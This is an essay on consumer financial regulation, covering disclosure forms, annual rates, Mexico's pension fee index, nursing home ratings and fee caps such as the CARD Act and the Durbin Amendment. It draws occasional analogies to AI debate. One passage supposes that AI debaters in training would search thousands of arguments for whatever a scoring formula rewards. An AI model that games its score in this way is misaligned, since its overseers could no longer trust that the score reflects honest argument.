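In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider start from the observation that most people dislike making complicated decisions and avoid the reading those decisions require. According to *TMI?*, Bubb's (2015) review of the book, they counted 49 disclosure documents at a typical mortgage signing. Each new document takes attention from the others. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure seems to cost nothing, so even a form that starts out short will grow.

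Ben-Shahar and Schneider reject simplification as a remedy because the decision stays complicated even when the form gets shorter. An annual percentage rate helps a borrower choose among 30-year fixed-rate loans, but it doesn't settle whether to take a shorter loan with higher monthly payments, or a cheaper loan with a penalty for early repayment. They accept that some forms improve understanding, but they count a form as a success only if people understand enough to decide well. By that standard, the mortgage prototype fell short for the 24% of borrowers who still could not pick the cheaper of two loans.

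Ben-Shahar found further support in a field experiment by Enrique Seira, Alan Elizondo and Eduardo Laguna-Müggenburg, which he reviewed in 2017 for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. A Mexican bank sent redesigned notices to tens of thousands of customers with large card debts, and the study followed more than 160,000 people. Some notices prominently displayed the customer's own interest rate, which had no effect on borrowing, missed payments or switching to another lender. Others stated how many months it would take to clear the debt, and more of those customers defaulted. Customers told they were riskier than average borrowed slightly less, while those told they were safer borrowed more.

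This is stronger evidence than a laboratory can provide, because the debts were real and the sample was very large. But the notices went to people who already owed a lot, and Ben-Shahar himself says their main problem was poverty. People with no spare money cannot repay faster after reading a better notice. They could still have moved their debt to a cheaper lender, but the notices did not get them to do so.

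Bubb accepts much of this criticism but rejects the conclusion. He argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider focus on disclosures meant to inform a careful decision and neglect those that work by attracting attention or provoking a feeling. When Starbucks posted calorie counts, customers bought 6% fewer calories per transaction, although a survey found no significant improvement in their knowledge of the counts. One study estimates that graphic warnings on Canadian cigarette packs reduced the share of people who smoke by 12% to 20%.

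Disclosures of this second kind work only if the regulator knows which way to steer consumers. Bubb thinks regulators may know this for smoking, and for fund fees, since hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same performance. In a debate, nobody knows in advance which side is right, so a format that steered the judge towards one answer would defeat the purpose of the debate. A template might still steer the judge in a way that is right whichever side is honest, for example by making it obvious when a debater has not answered an objection.

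Bubb would replace the presumption against disclosure with tests of individual forms. Harvey agrees that standard credit card disclosure has failed, but blames the assumption that one form can suit everyone. Harvey would let issuers tailor disclosure to customers' race, sex and other characteristics, which American law now forbids them to collect for that purpose. Tailoring would make it harder for two people to compare their offers and would give issuers back some of the control that the box was meant to take away.

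Models of hidden charges offer another defence of disclosure. Most of these experiments measured how customers responded while prices stayed the same. A small average effect on readers could still matter if it moved the market past Gabaix and Laibson's threshold, beyond which hiding a charge is no longer profitable. The fund and loan experiments show little sign of this, because people who saw the simpler text mostly made the same choices as those who did not.

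Some of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections apply less to AI debate than to shopping, because a judge's job is to read the exchange and an AI judge doesn't get bored. But their objection to simplification applies fully, because a judge given a summary of a forty-step argument still has to check all forty steps.

### Investment documents in the European Union and the UK

The European Union prescribes a longer document for investments. Since 2018, firms that sell packaged investments to the public, such as structured products and insurance policies with an investment element, have had to provide a key information document. Most ordinary retail funds joined them in 2023. The document may fill at most three A4 pages and must answer set questions in a set order:

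- What is the product?
- What are the risks, and what could the investor get in return?
- What happens if the provider cannot pay?
- What does it cost?
- How long should the investor hold it, and can they withdraw money early?
- How can the investor complain?

The EU prescribes many of the calculations as well as the layout. Every product gets a risk score from 1 to 7, and a table shows how much the costs reduce the yearly return. Firms must also show what an investor might get back in a stressed market and in unfavourable, moderate and favourable conditions. Critics soon called these performance scenarios misleading.

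The original method based the scenarios for many products on the previous five years of returns. In a simplified version, the unfavourable result is one that the product should fall below only one time in ten:

final value = amount invested × exp(μT − 1.28σ√T).

Here μ is the average yearly return over the previous five years, σ is how much returns vary from year to year, and T is the number of years ahead. Suppose a fund has returned 12% a year in a rising market, with σ at 15%. Over the next five years, €10,000 would grow to about €11,900 in the unfavourable scenario and €18,200 in the moderate one. If the fund had lost 2% a year instead, the unfavourable figure would be about €5,900. The fund looks safest after its price has risen most, which is often a poor time to assume that the rise will continue.

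Share prices had risen for years when the document was introduced, and in January 2018 the FCA warned that some scenarios might be too optimistic. A firm that agreed could not substitute a more cautious figure, because the method was compulsory, so it could only add an explanation elsewhere. By preventing dishonest firms from exaggerating, the rule also prevented honest ones from correcting a bad estimate. Debate designers would run the same risk if they made both sides calculate their confidence by a fixed formula.

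The EU changed how the scenarios are calculated in 2023. For most funds, the unfavourable, moderate and favourable scenarios now come from the worst, middle and best results over a longer period, usually at least ten years. The UK kept the document after leaving the EU but dropped the numerical scenarios and told firms to describe in words what could raise or lower the return.

UK and EU rules have since diverged further. Under rules the FCA published in December 2025, firms must still use common methods to calculate figures such as costs, but they no longer have to follow a fixed template. The rules come fully into force in June 2027. The EU's 2026 revision keeps a standard document, adds an at-a-glance section with the main facts, and requires the data in machine-readable form.

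The British approach lets firms test different designs on their customers and use the one people understand best. It also lets them make an unflattering figure harder to notice, as American card issuers did with small type. The EU's approach makes each fact easier to find because it is in the same place in every document. With machine-readable data, a comparison site could put hundreds of products into one table without anyone reading the documents, but a badly chosen formula would then mislead people about all of them.

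## Annual rates, fee indexes and other single comparison figures

A disclosure box lists a product's prices, and the buyer has to combine them. A comparison figure combines them into one number. The right formula depends on how much the buyer will borrow or save and for how long, so a regulator who sets one formula for everybody has to guess the amount and the period.

### What an annual rate assumes

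The annual percentage rate (APR) on a loan is the yearly interest rate at which the borrower's payments would exactly repay it, counting interest, fees and any other compulsory costs. If a borrower receives an amount L and makes payments P₁, P₂ and so on after t₁, t₂ and so on years, the APR is the value of r for which

L = P₁ ÷ (1 + r)^t₁ + P₂ ÷ (1 + r)^t₂ + …

One lender offers £1,200, repaid in three monthly payments of £610.08. The interest rate is about 24.5% a month, so the debt grows to £1,494 before the first payment cuts it to £884, and the third payment clears it. Compounded over twelve months, that rate gives an APR of roughly 1,300%. Another lender offers £1,200 for six monthly payments of £339.60, which is 17.6% a month, or an APR of 600%. The six-month loan has less than half the APR but costs £838 in interest, compared with £630 for the three-month loan, because the borrower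 pays interest for twice as long.

Both figures are correct, but the APR is the better guide for someone who could repay either loan on the same schedule, and the total is better for someone who will follow each lender's schedule. No formula can determine which kind of borrower is reading the advertisement or what rate the lender will offer them. British lenders advertise a "representative" APR and expect at least 51% of the resulting agreements to be at or below that rate, so almost half of the customers may pay more.

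### How people use the rate

These two loans come from an FCA experiment reported in *Navigating the Disclosure Trade-off* (Sheth, Hayes and colleagues, 2026), whose annex lists the loans' terms. In the experiment, 14,766 people compared three pairs of imaginary loans online, with a bonus for identifying the loan that would cost less in total. Everyone saw the amount and length of each loan, but six randomly assigned groups saw different information about the cost.

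Among those who saw only APRs, 61% picked the loan with the lower APR in all three pairs. This was the right answer in two pairs, and more than 80% of the group got each of them right. Only 17% were right on the pair described above, where the loan with the lower APR was the wrong answer. Yet 47% of the same group later said, correctly, that a loan with a higher APR can sometimes cost less, so many people apparently knew of the exception and did not apply it.

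| Information shown | Loans of equal length, lower APR cheaper | Loans of different length, lower APR cheaper | Loans of different length, lower APR dearer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APR only (share correct) | over 80% | over 80% | 17% |
| APR and total repayable | +4 points | +7 points | +53 points |
| APR and repayment per £1 borrowed | no clear change | −3 points | +35 points |
| APR and a note that loan length affects cost | no clear change | −3 points | no clear change |
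| APR for one loan, pounds for the other | −40 points | −15 points | +31 points |

A sixth group saw the APR, the total and the monthly payment. The monthly payment did not make people more accurate than the total alone, but it made them more confident.

Seeing the total improved people's choices but had no statistically significant effect on their answers to any of the three questions about how credit works. The written note raised the share who could define an APR from 38% to about 45%, but those people were no better at finding the cheaper loan. This fits the earlier experiments on simpler forms, in which people learned facts without changing their decisions. The total helped because it spared people the arithmetic. Even so, in the pair where the lower-APR loan cost more, a quarter of those who saw both totals chose it as the cheaper one.

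Seeing the total also changed which loan people said they would prefer. In the same pair, 14% of the APR-only group preferred the cheaper loan, and showing the totals raised that share by 43 percentage points. Showing the monthly payments as well reduced the gain to 33 points, probably because the cheaper loan required £610 a month instead of £340. A figure that ranks loans by total cost doesn't account for people on tight budgets, who may sensibly pay more overall to avoid missing a payment.

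The largest loss came from mixing measures. In the pair of loans of equal length, one showed an APR of 29.9% and the other showed a total of £1,432.80 on £1,200 borrowed. The 29.9% loan was cheaper, with £198 in interest against £233. A reader who takes 29.9% of £1,200 gets £359 and concludes the opposite, because this calculation ignores that the borrower pays down the debt during the year. The mistake is easy to make, but Sheth and colleagues did not establish that people made it. Mixed measures helped only where the rule of thumb about low APRs gave the wrong answer, and people's confidence fell even there.

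Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping a common rate and letting lenders add figures in pounds. They did not test whether the total could replace the APR. They also excluded credit cards and held lenders' behaviour fixed. Outside the experiment, a lender that had to advertise the total could redesign its loans to reduce it. It could shorten them, which would lower the total but raise the monthly payment, or move costs into charges for missed payments, which the total omits.

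### When lenders stopped quoting dollars

American mail-order catalogues provide some evidence of how lenders respond. In 1954, a customer who bought a $200 television on credit from Montgomery Ward added $19.50 to the price and paid $13 a month. The catalogue gave no interest rate, but anyone could divide $219.50 by $13 to find that the debt would take 17 months to repay. Around 1960, the catalogue companies introduced revolving credit, the forerunner of the credit card, and stated the charge as a percentage of the outstanding balance.

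In *Interest Rates*, Zaki reconstructed the cost of catalogue retailers' credit plans from catalogues published between 1928 and 1994. Two smaller companies, Spiegel and Aldens, dropped dollar pricing as soon as they adopted revolving credit, in 1958 and 1960. The annual rate on a $200 purchase immediately rose from about 14% or 15% to 18%, although the companies' own borrowing costs had not jumped. Their credit sales then grew quickly. Sears and Montgomery Ward, which could borrow more cheaply, also charged 18% for revolving credit but kept dollar-priced plans at the old rates, Sears for another 19 years and Montgomery Ward for another 10. Rates on revolving credit also followed the lenders' borrowing costs less closely than rates on dollar-priced plans did.

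J.C. Penney charged about 16.8% for revolving credit, less than its rivals, which never felt obliged to match it. Sears, Montgomery Ward and Spiegel had spent years opposing a legal requirement to quote annual instead of monthly rates. They dropped their opposition when they realized that monthly rates would help J.C. Penney advertise its lower rate. In 1974 J.C. Penney raised its rate to its competitors' level, and the head of its credit division later explained that "consumers have generally not been rate-sensitive".

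The companies changed the product and the way they quoted its price at the same time, so we cannot tell from the catalogues whether the new quotation caused the increase. Revolving credit may have cost more to run or attracted riskier customers, but Zaki argues that neither explains why its price also stopped following the lenders' costs. Legal limits on interest rates might explain that, since 18% was a common ceiling. However, rates stayed high when funding became cheaper, and credit sales kept growing when funding became more expensive, which would be odd if the ceiling had been forcing lenders to ration credit.

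Zaki tested the effect of how credit prices are quoted in an online experiment where people could buy goods on credit plans with identical payments, priced either in dollars or as a rate. When asked how many months a purchase would take to pay off, nearly 60% of those shown dollar prices answered correctly, compared with at most 20% of those shown rates. The question favours dollars, because it needs only division, while the rate version requires compound interest. The purchases are better evidence, because people who saw rates behaved much the same at 18% as at 42%, whereas those who saw dollars used less credit as it became more expensive. Some people who saw rates bought things they would not otherwise have bought, and others avoided credit that would have been worth using.

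These results are compatible with the British experiment, in which people relied heavily on rates, because the participants faced different decisions. The British participants saw two loans side by side and had to say which was cheaper, while Zaki's had to decide whether to borrow at all. People can rank two rates without knowing what either loan will cost them, so an annual rate may help borrowers choose between lenders but do little to show them whether a loan is worth taking.

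### Mexico's pension fee index

Mexico's government went further and combined two different fees into a new index. Under a system that began in 1997, 6.5% of each formally employed worker's salary goes into a personal pension account, and the worker chooses a private company to manage it. Duarte and Hastings (2012), in *Fettered Consumers and Sophisticated Firms*, studied official records of these accounts from 2004 to 2006. The government restricted investments so tightly that no manager consistently outperformed the others, which left fees as the main reason to choose one over another.

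Managers charged a balance fee on existing savings and a salary fee, which they took from new contributions but quoted as a percentage of salary. This made the salary fee look small. When the contribution is 6.5% of salary, a fee of 1% of salary takes about 15% of it. Before the reform, workers who changed managers gave little attention to either fee, and the typical one moved to a slightly more expensive manager.

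The pension regulator, CONSAR, already published an index that combined the fees. To calculate it, CONSAR projected the account of a worker with an assumed salary, balance and length of membership at a 5% return after inflation, then found the single balance fee that would leave the same savings. In July 2005 CONSAR shortened the projection from 25 years to one. It also required managers to print a table of the new index on the front page of every account statement. Before workers could switch managers, they had to sign a form confirming that they had seen it.

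| Manager, June 2005 | Salary fee | Balance fee | 25-year index (rank of 15) | One-year index (rank of 15) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actinver | 1.03% | 0.20% | 0.55 (1) | 2.02 (2) |
| Inbursa | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.67 (4) | 1.53 (1) |
| Banamex | 1.70% | 0% | 0.80 (8) | 3.49 (12) |
| Banorte Generali | 1.40% | 0.50% | 1.07 (14) | 3.40 (8) |

Banorte Generali rose six places and Banamex fell four, although neither had changed its fees. Over 25 years savings build up and the balance fee applies to them again and again, so it weighs heavily in the index. Over a single year the salary fee dominates. The one-year index was close to

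2 × salary fee + balance fee.

Those weights suit a worker whose savings equal about half a year's salary, since 1% of salary is then 2% of the balance. Anyone who has left formal employment pays no salary fee, so the weights don't suit them.

### An invented example

Suppose an index is based on a balance of one year's salary, and a worker who has saved three years' salary must choose between two firms.

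| | Firm A | Firm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salary fee | 1.0% of salary | 0.5% of salary |
| Balance fee | 0.5% of balance | 0.9% of balance |
| Yearly cost on the index | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5% of salary | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4% of salary |
| Yearly cost to this worker | 1.0 + (3 × 0.5) = 2.5% of salary | 0.5 + (3 × 0.9) = 3.2% of salary |

Firm B looks cheaper on the index but would cost this worker 700 pesos more a year on a salary of 100,000 pesos. Firm B is cheaper only for workers whose balance is below 1.25 times their salary. If the worker leaves formal employment, the salary fee disappears and the gap widens, with fees of 1.5% of the old salary at firm A and 2.7% at firm B.

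Firm A also has a reason to copy firm B's fees, since it would then rank better on the index and collect more from every customer with a large balance.

### How workers and firms responded

Real workers followed the index when they switched managers. Before July 2005, 40.4% of switchers chose a manager with a lower index. Afterwards 63.6% did, but more than a third of them (22.9% of all switchers) chose a manager that Duarte and Hastings expected to cost them more. People who had no formal job during the whole period also moved towards managers with lower salary fees, even though they did not pay those fees.

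Switchers still did better on average. The share who moved to a manager that was cheaper for them rose from 41.6% to 55.9%, because most switchers had formal jobs and paid the salary fee. If fees had stayed the same, the index would have been a modest success.

Managers needed approval to change their fees, so most changes came early in 2006 and 2007. Managers cut salary fees and raised balance fees. The formula let a manager cut its salary fee by one percentage point, raise its balance fee by about 2.1 points, and keep the same index. This trade was profitable for any manager whose customers' total savings exceeded about half of the total salaries on which they paid contributions. Many accounts belonged to people who had left formal employment and had savings but no current salary. These customers almost never switched managers, so a manager could charge them more while using a lower index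 to attract people with jobs.

Duarte and Hastings then calculated the most profitable fees for each manager, assuming its competitors' fees stayed the same. Every manager would have done best with no balance fee under the old index, and with no salary fee and a balance fee of 1.5% to 3.4% under the new one. Actual fees moved in that direction but not as far, except at Inbursa, which kept the same fees throughout.

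The changes hurt poorer workers. Comparing fees in June 2005 with those in December 2007, Duarte and Hastings estimate that expected costs fell by 13.5% overall, but rose by 43.5% for women and 50.2% for men in the lowest-paid quarter of switchers. Switchers earned more than other members, so this quarter corresponds to roughly the poorer half of all workers. Costs for everyone else fell by 14% to 22%. Low-paid workers spent more time outside formal employment and switched less often, so they paid the higher balance fees and got little benefit from the lower salary fees.

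Duarte and Hastings conclude that the firms' response erased the gains from the policy, which is hard to reconcile with their own estimate of a 13.5% overall saving. More accurately, better-paid workers kept the gains and low-paid workers ended up worse off than before. The estimates rely on a model of future employment and switching, and the study had no comparison group. Several new managers entered the market in those years and may have pushed some fees down, but their competition would not explain why balance fees rose.

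### Report cards for nursing homes

Mexico's index included the balance fee but gave it too little weight. Other rules leave some features out, as in the two-task model, where rewarding measured work can draw effort away from unmeasured work. In 2002 the US government began publishing about ten quality measures for every nursing home, such as the share of residents who were confined to bed. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that scores improved on the published measures and got worse on unpublished ones. Families began to respond to the published measures when choosing a home. The homes did not appear to cut the resources they put into care, which suggests that they moved effort from unpublished kinds of quality to published ones.

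The unpublished scores came from inspectors, who checked about 190 aspects of each home before and after the reform. The government introduced the policy in six states in April 2002 and extended it nationwide that November, so Lu, in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, could compare 5,434 homes inside and outside the six states. In those states, inspectors recorded about 1.2 more violations per inspection than they would have without the policy. Nearly all of the additional violations concerned residents' quality of life or the running of the home. Unpublished aspects of medical and nursing care did not clearly change, perhaps because some work that improves published care measures also improves other care. Nonprofit and for-profit homes responded in the same way.

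That comparison covers only a few months, which gave homes little time to hire staff or change their routines. Over the longer period from 1999 to 2005, unpublished aspects of care for short-stay patients improved overall. The early decline may have been temporary or limited to things outside clinical care, such as residents' daily lives.

In 2008 the US government combined nursing homes' inspection, staffing and quality measures into a single rating of one to five stars. Lu (2023), in *Residents at Risk*, told a Senate committee that one-star homes then lost market share while five-star homes gained it. Homes therefore had good reason to raise their ratings, even dishonestly. UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings* (2017) reports an estimate that at least 6% of homes inflated their self-reported measures.

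Inspections are harder to falsify, but nursing homes can prepare for them. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, used daily payroll records to show that homes bring in extra nurses and admit fewer patients during an inspection, then return to normal as soon as the inspectors leave. An inspection therefore tends to make a home look better than it usually is.

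The ratings were still useful. Chen and Dillender compared patients who entered a high-rated or low-rated home largely because it was closer. Those in high-rated homes were about 5% less likely to die within 90 days. If every home improves by a similar amount for inspections, the best ones still get the highest ratings. But the ratings predicted survival less well among homes that added the most staff during inspections.

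### When a figure becomes a target

Buyers need a comparison figure to rank offers correctly, and it can do so even if the figure for each offer is wrong. If two nursing homes inflate their ratings by the same amount, a patient choosing between them loses little. The inflation matters more to a regulator who uses the ratings to decide which homes are safe enough to stay open, because it can lift an unsafe home over the threshold.

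A ranking by a single figure becomes unreliable when sellers can improve the figure by making the product worse for some buyers. Mexico's formula counted one point on the balance fee as about half a point on the salary fee, but it mattered far more than that to many workers and to the managers' profits. A regulator could check for this problem before publishing a formula. Duarte and Hastings found that the new formula alone gave managers an incentive to restructure their fees, even if workers had kept choosing exactly as before. CONSAR had the salary and balance records it needed to run much the same calculation in advance.

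It could also have printed each worker's own expected cost on the statement instead of using a common formula. A manager could then have lowered a worker's figure only by charging that worker less. But workers would still have had to read their statements, and those who had left formal employment seldom acted on theirs. Duarte and Hastings leave open whether personal figures would work better than having an employer or the government choose for everyone.

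Any score in an AI debate, such as one based on the probabilities debaters give their subclaims, gives debaters the same incentive to search for whatever scores well. Mexican managers usually changed their fees once a year, but a debater in training can test thousands of arguments on the same scoring formula.

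## Caps and bans on fees

A cap limits a charge directly, so it can help people who never read a disclosure box or look at an index. The usual objection is that sellers will recover the money through other charges. When the Biden administration proposed to ban several "junk fees", the Cato Institute (2023) replied that customers would pay about the same in total, and that there was "no pot of gold here for regulation to transfer" to households. American banks had made a similar argument against limits on credit card fees, and some economists who favoured those limits shared the worry.

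### How much of a fee comes back

If a cap removes revenue f per customer, and firms recover a share r of it through other prices, the average customer gains

(1 − r) × f.

Suppose a cap cuts a bank's late fees by $30 a year per customer. If the bank recovers a tenth of that by raising its interest rates, r is 0.1 and the average customer gains $27. Suppose also that an airline charges $30 for a checked bag and one passenger in three checks one, so the fee brings in $10 per passenger. If the government bans the fee and the airline recovers 95% of it through fares, fares rise by $9.50 and the average passenger gains 50 cents. Passengers who check a bag save $20.50, and the rest pay $9.50 more. A ban can therefore move money between customers even when it saves them almost nothing overall.

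r is 1 in Gabaix and Laibson's model and negative in Heidhues and colleagues' model, where the headline price also falls.

Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2014), in *A Simple Framework for Estimating Consumer Benefits from Regulating Hidden Fees*, show how to estimate r before a cap takes effect. They need two numbers. One is the pass-through rate p, the share of a rise in costs that firms in the market normally add to their prices. The other is the salience s of the fee, which runs from 0 if customers ignore it when choosing a product to 1 if they take full account of it. Then

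r = s + (1 − s) × p.

Of each dollar the firm loses in fees, customers already counted s dollars as part of the price. The firm can raise its main price by that much without losing business, because customers see the same total. They had ignored the remaining 1 − s dollars, so losing that money affects the firm like a rise in costs, and the firm passes on the usual share p of it.

The share of the fee that comes back is small only if both numbers are low. In a perfectly competitive market p is 1, so r is 1 even if firms had hidden the fee well. It is also 1 if customers take full account of the fee, even if competition is weak.

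For credit cards, Lawrence Ausubel found in 1991 that issuers passed on almost none of the changes in their own borrowing costs, which suggests a p near 0. An industry consultant remarked that very few cardholders switch cards over a high late fee, and Agarwal and colleagues set s at 0.1. The formula then gives an r of 0.1, so issuers recover 10 cents for each dollar lost. Air fares, by contrast, followed the price of jet fuel almost one for one, so p is about 1 and a ban on baggage fees would save the average passenger nothing. That estimate is imprecise, however, and p could be as low as 0.71, which would let passengers keep up to 29 cents of each dollar.

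The card figure is a weaker test of the formula than it looks, because Agarwal and colleagues chose a value for s after they knew what had happened to card prices. The formula also assumes that the cap does not make people more attentive to the main price, which rules out the benefit that Heidhues and colleagues describe.

### The CARD Act's limits on credit card fees

The CARD Act of 2009 restricted several credit card penalty fees. From February 2010, issuers could charge for exceeding a credit limit only if the customer had agreed to such charges in advance. From August 2010, they could generally charge no more than $25 for a late payment, or $35 if one of the customer's previous six payments had also been late. A late fee could not be larger than the minimum payment due, and issuers could no longer charge customers for leaving a card unused.

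*Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, by Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and the same two colleagues, uses records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest card-issuing banks from 2008 to 2011. It compares changes in consumer cards with changes in small-business cards, which the law did not cover. The two products are very similar. The same divisions of most banks issue both, applicants guarantee the debt personally, and banks screen them by personal credit score. Before the law, fees and interest charges on the two had moved in parallel.

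| Fees per year, as a percentage of the average balance | Credit score below 660, before the law | Change due to the law | Credit score of 660 or more, before the law | Change due to the law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exceeding the credit limit | 3.8 | −3.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Late payment | 5.9 | −1.5 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| All other fees | 5.1 | no clear change | 1.5 | no clear change |
| Total | 14.7 | −5.3 | 3.2 | −0.5 |

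About 30% of accounts had credit scores below 660, and their holders saved an average of $57.69 a year. Across all accounts, the limits reduced the cost of borrowing by 1.6% of average daily balances. Americans owed $744 billion on their credit cards in early 2010, so the saving comes to about $11.9 billion a year.

Fees for exceeding the credit limit fell almost to zero. Banks mostly kept approving these transactions without charging a fee, rather than refusing them. Customers did not pay late more often when late fees fell. Banks did charge the highest late fees the rule allowed. In August 2010 they cut the typical late fee from $40 to $25. By November they were charging $35 more often than $25, because enough customers had paid late again and could be charged the higher fee.

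Agarwal and colleagues found no offsetting rise in interest charges. For borrowers with low credit scores, who had paid most of the fees, they estimated r at −0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error excludes values above 0.61, which is enough to reject a full offset, so Gabaix and Laibson's model does not describe this market well. But the result doesn't confirm the model of Heidhues and colleagues, because interest charges could have fallen by as much as 80% of the lost fees, or risen by half of them, and the study might not have detected it.

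The comparison would also miss a rise in interest rates on both consumer and business cards, but rates did not rise noticeably on either. Banks also did not clearly raise annual fees, charge merchants more, or set higher rates on new accounts, which they could price more freely. Their spending on funding, rewards, marketing and operations did fall relative to business cards, by about an eighth of the lost fees, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too small to matter. The evidence on the supply of credit is weaker. The study cannot rule out a drop of a quarter in credit limits for low-score borrowers, and its count of new accounts is too noisy to support a conclusion. It also has less than two years of data after the law, so it could not show whether banks invented new fees later.

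The CARD Act also required a new disclosure, whose effect can be compared with that of the fee limits in the same market. Monthly statements had to show how long the debt would last if the customer made only minimum payments, and what monthly payment would clear it in three years. The share of customers paying roughly the three-year amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues detected no change in total repayments. The notice saved customers at most $57 million a year, even assuming that everyone who switched to the three-year amount had previously paid nothing. That is about one two-hundredth of what the fee limits saved. Many people who banked online probably never saw the notice, because banks put it only in the full statement.

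The fee limits worked without any effort from customers, while the notice helped only those who read it and then increased their payments. A disclosure rule may still be worth adding to a cap. In the model in *The Effects of Regulating Hidden Add-on Costs* (Ko and Williams, 2015), either rule can do harm by itself. But adding a cap never makes matters worse if disclosure is already compulsory, and adding compulsory disclosure never makes matters worse if the cap is tight enough.

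### Limits on raising a borrower's interest rate

The CARD Act also limited how freely issuers could raise a customer's interest rate after opening the account. Issuers had raised rates when they learned that a customer was riskier than expected or unlikely to leave. Nelson (2025), in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, found that before the law about half of all accounts carrying debt had at least one such increase per year, and afterwards almost none did.

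Issuers could no longer start everyone at a low rate and later raise it for some, so rates moved closer together. Among people with the same credit score, the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of interest rates on established accounts shrank from about 7.5 percentage points to 5. Part of the narrowing came from the lowest quarter of rates, which rose relative to the average by more than one point for most borrowers with good scores and by more than two for those with poor scores.

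Nelson then built a model of the market to estimate who gained. Average prices fell, as the earlier study found, and customers gained overall at every level of credit score. But for over 30% of the safest borrowers with low scores, credit now cost more than they were willing to pay. The people who gained most in that group were those whose scores had recently been good and who could keep the rates they had signed up for, while young people applying for a first card were more likely to lose.

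Costs moved from one group of customers to another without any new fee, which the formula (1 − r)f would not show because it averages over all customers. Nelson also finds that customers gained overall only because issuers had been charging far more than their costs, with a mark-up above 40% for a typical low-score borrower. If mark-ups had been small, the same limits could have left customers worse off.

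### The cap on debit card fees

When someone pays with a debit card, the shop's bank pays the customer's bank an interchange fee, and the shop bears the cost. The Durbin Amendment, part of a 2010 financial reform law, capped this fee for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. In October 2011, the fee on an average purchase of $38 fell from 43 cents to 24 cents. Senator Richard Durbin expected shops to pass the savings on through lower prices.

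The working paper *Price Regulation in Two-Sided Markets* (Mukharlyamov and Sarin, 2019) compared 46 banking groups above the threshold with 405 below it. The large banks lost $5.5 billion a year and recovered 42% of that by charging more for current accounts. The share of basic accounts without a monthly fee fell from 61% to 28%, and the average fee rose from $3.07 to $5.92 a month. Banks waive the fee for customers who keep enough money in the account, so poorer customers paid most of the increase.

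Two Federal Reserve economists, Manuszak and Wozniak, found similar results in *The Impact of Price Controls in Two-sided Markets* (2017). They estimated that 65.2% of accounts at the large banks would have been free without the cap, but only 30% were, according to the ABA Banking Journal, a trade publication for bankers. Smaller banks, which were exempt from the cap, also raised their fees, probably because their large competitors had become more expensive. Comparing large banks with small ones would therefore tend to understate how much the cap raised fees.

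To see what shops did with their savings, Mukharlyamov and Sarin studied petrol stations, which sell a standard product and change their prices daily. Prices fell only in areas where the savings were large, and on average stations passed on at most 28% of what they saved. If other shops behaved the same way, the rule, which was meant to help consumers, left them at least $0.8 billion a year worse off, because they gained at most $1.5 billion from lower prices and paid $2.3 billion more in account fees.

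*The Unanticipated Costs and Consequences of Federal Reserve Regulation of Debit Card Interchange Fees* (Progressive Policy Institute, 2025) cites a survey from a year after the cap that suggests even 28% may be too high. Only 1.2% of merchants said they had passed on any savings, while 77.2% had not changed their prices and 21.6% had raised them. Some merchants had no savings to pass on because card networks stopped discounting fees on small purchases and began charging the maximum on all of them. A café selling $3 coffees could therefore pay more than before.

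The cap did not cover credit cards, which carry higher fees for shops. In the published version of the study, Mukharlyamov and Sarin (2025) conclude that the rule probably sped up the move from debit to credit, which reduced the shops' savings and may have eliminated them. *Who Ultimately Pays Credit Card Interchange Fees?* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2026) summarizes research estimating that customers of the large banks lost about $9.6 billion, counting both free accounts and debit card rewards. In that analysis, credit card users gained the most because they paid lower shop prices and kept their rewards. That conclusion depends on shops lowering their prices, but the petrol stations mostly did not lower theirs.

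### Indian mutual funds

The Indian regulator's rules on mutual fund charges caused a different kind of displacement. Funds once recovered the cost of marketing a new fund either by deducting an entry charge when someone invested or by taking the money gradually from the fund's assets. With an entry charge of 2%, a person who invested 10,000 rupees would see at once that only 9,800 had gone into the fund. If the fund instead took 6% over three years, the first statement would show the full 10,000, and the charge would look like slightly poorer performance.

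In April 2006 the regulator banned the gradual charge for open-end funds, which let investors withdraw at any time, but left it legal for closed-end funds, which run for a fixed period. It extended the ban to closed-end funds 22 months later. Santosh Anagol and Hugh Kim used the interval as a natural experiment in *The Impact of Shrouded Fees* (2012). In the 66 months before the first ban, fund companies started two closed-end funds, which raised $42 million. In the 22 months between the bans, they started 45, which raised $7.6 billion. In the 20 months after the second ban, they started none.

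Anagol and Kim estimate that investors lost about $500 million to fund companies as a result. The companies could sell a different product in which the old fee was still legal, so they didn't need to add a fee to the one the rule covered. Investors paid a higher charge and had less freedom to withdraw their money. The new funds appeared when the gap in the rule opened and stopped appearing when it closed, which is strong evidence that the gap caused the boom.

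### Why the results differ

Coverage explains the Indian case best. The rule applied to one type of fund, and the same investors could buy a close substitute with the same charge. The debit cap did not cover account fees or credit cards. The CARD Act covered both the main penalty fees and later increases in interest rates, so a bank that lost late fees could not impose a higher rate on the customers who had been paying them. But coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because banks could still set higher rates on new accounts and raise annual fees, and they did neither to any clear extent.

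Applicants noticed those remaining charges most. A bank that replaced a late fee, which few people considered, with a higher advertised rate could have driven applicants away. Indian fund companies had the opposite incentive, because the substitute was harder to see than the entry charge. Before imposing a cap, a regulator can list the charges that the cap would not cover and ask whether customers are more or less likely to notice them than the capped charge.

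Monthly account fees are also easy to notice, yet banks raised them after the debit cap. Shops had been paying part of the cost of free accounts, and when their contribution shrank, each new account was worth less to the bank. Depositors had never considered the interchange fee when choosing a bank, so s was close to zero and the lost revenue counts as a rise in costs in the formula. A recovery of 42% would then mean that banks pass on about 42% of such a rise. That places them between card issuers, who passed on almost nothing, and airlines, who passed on nearly everything.

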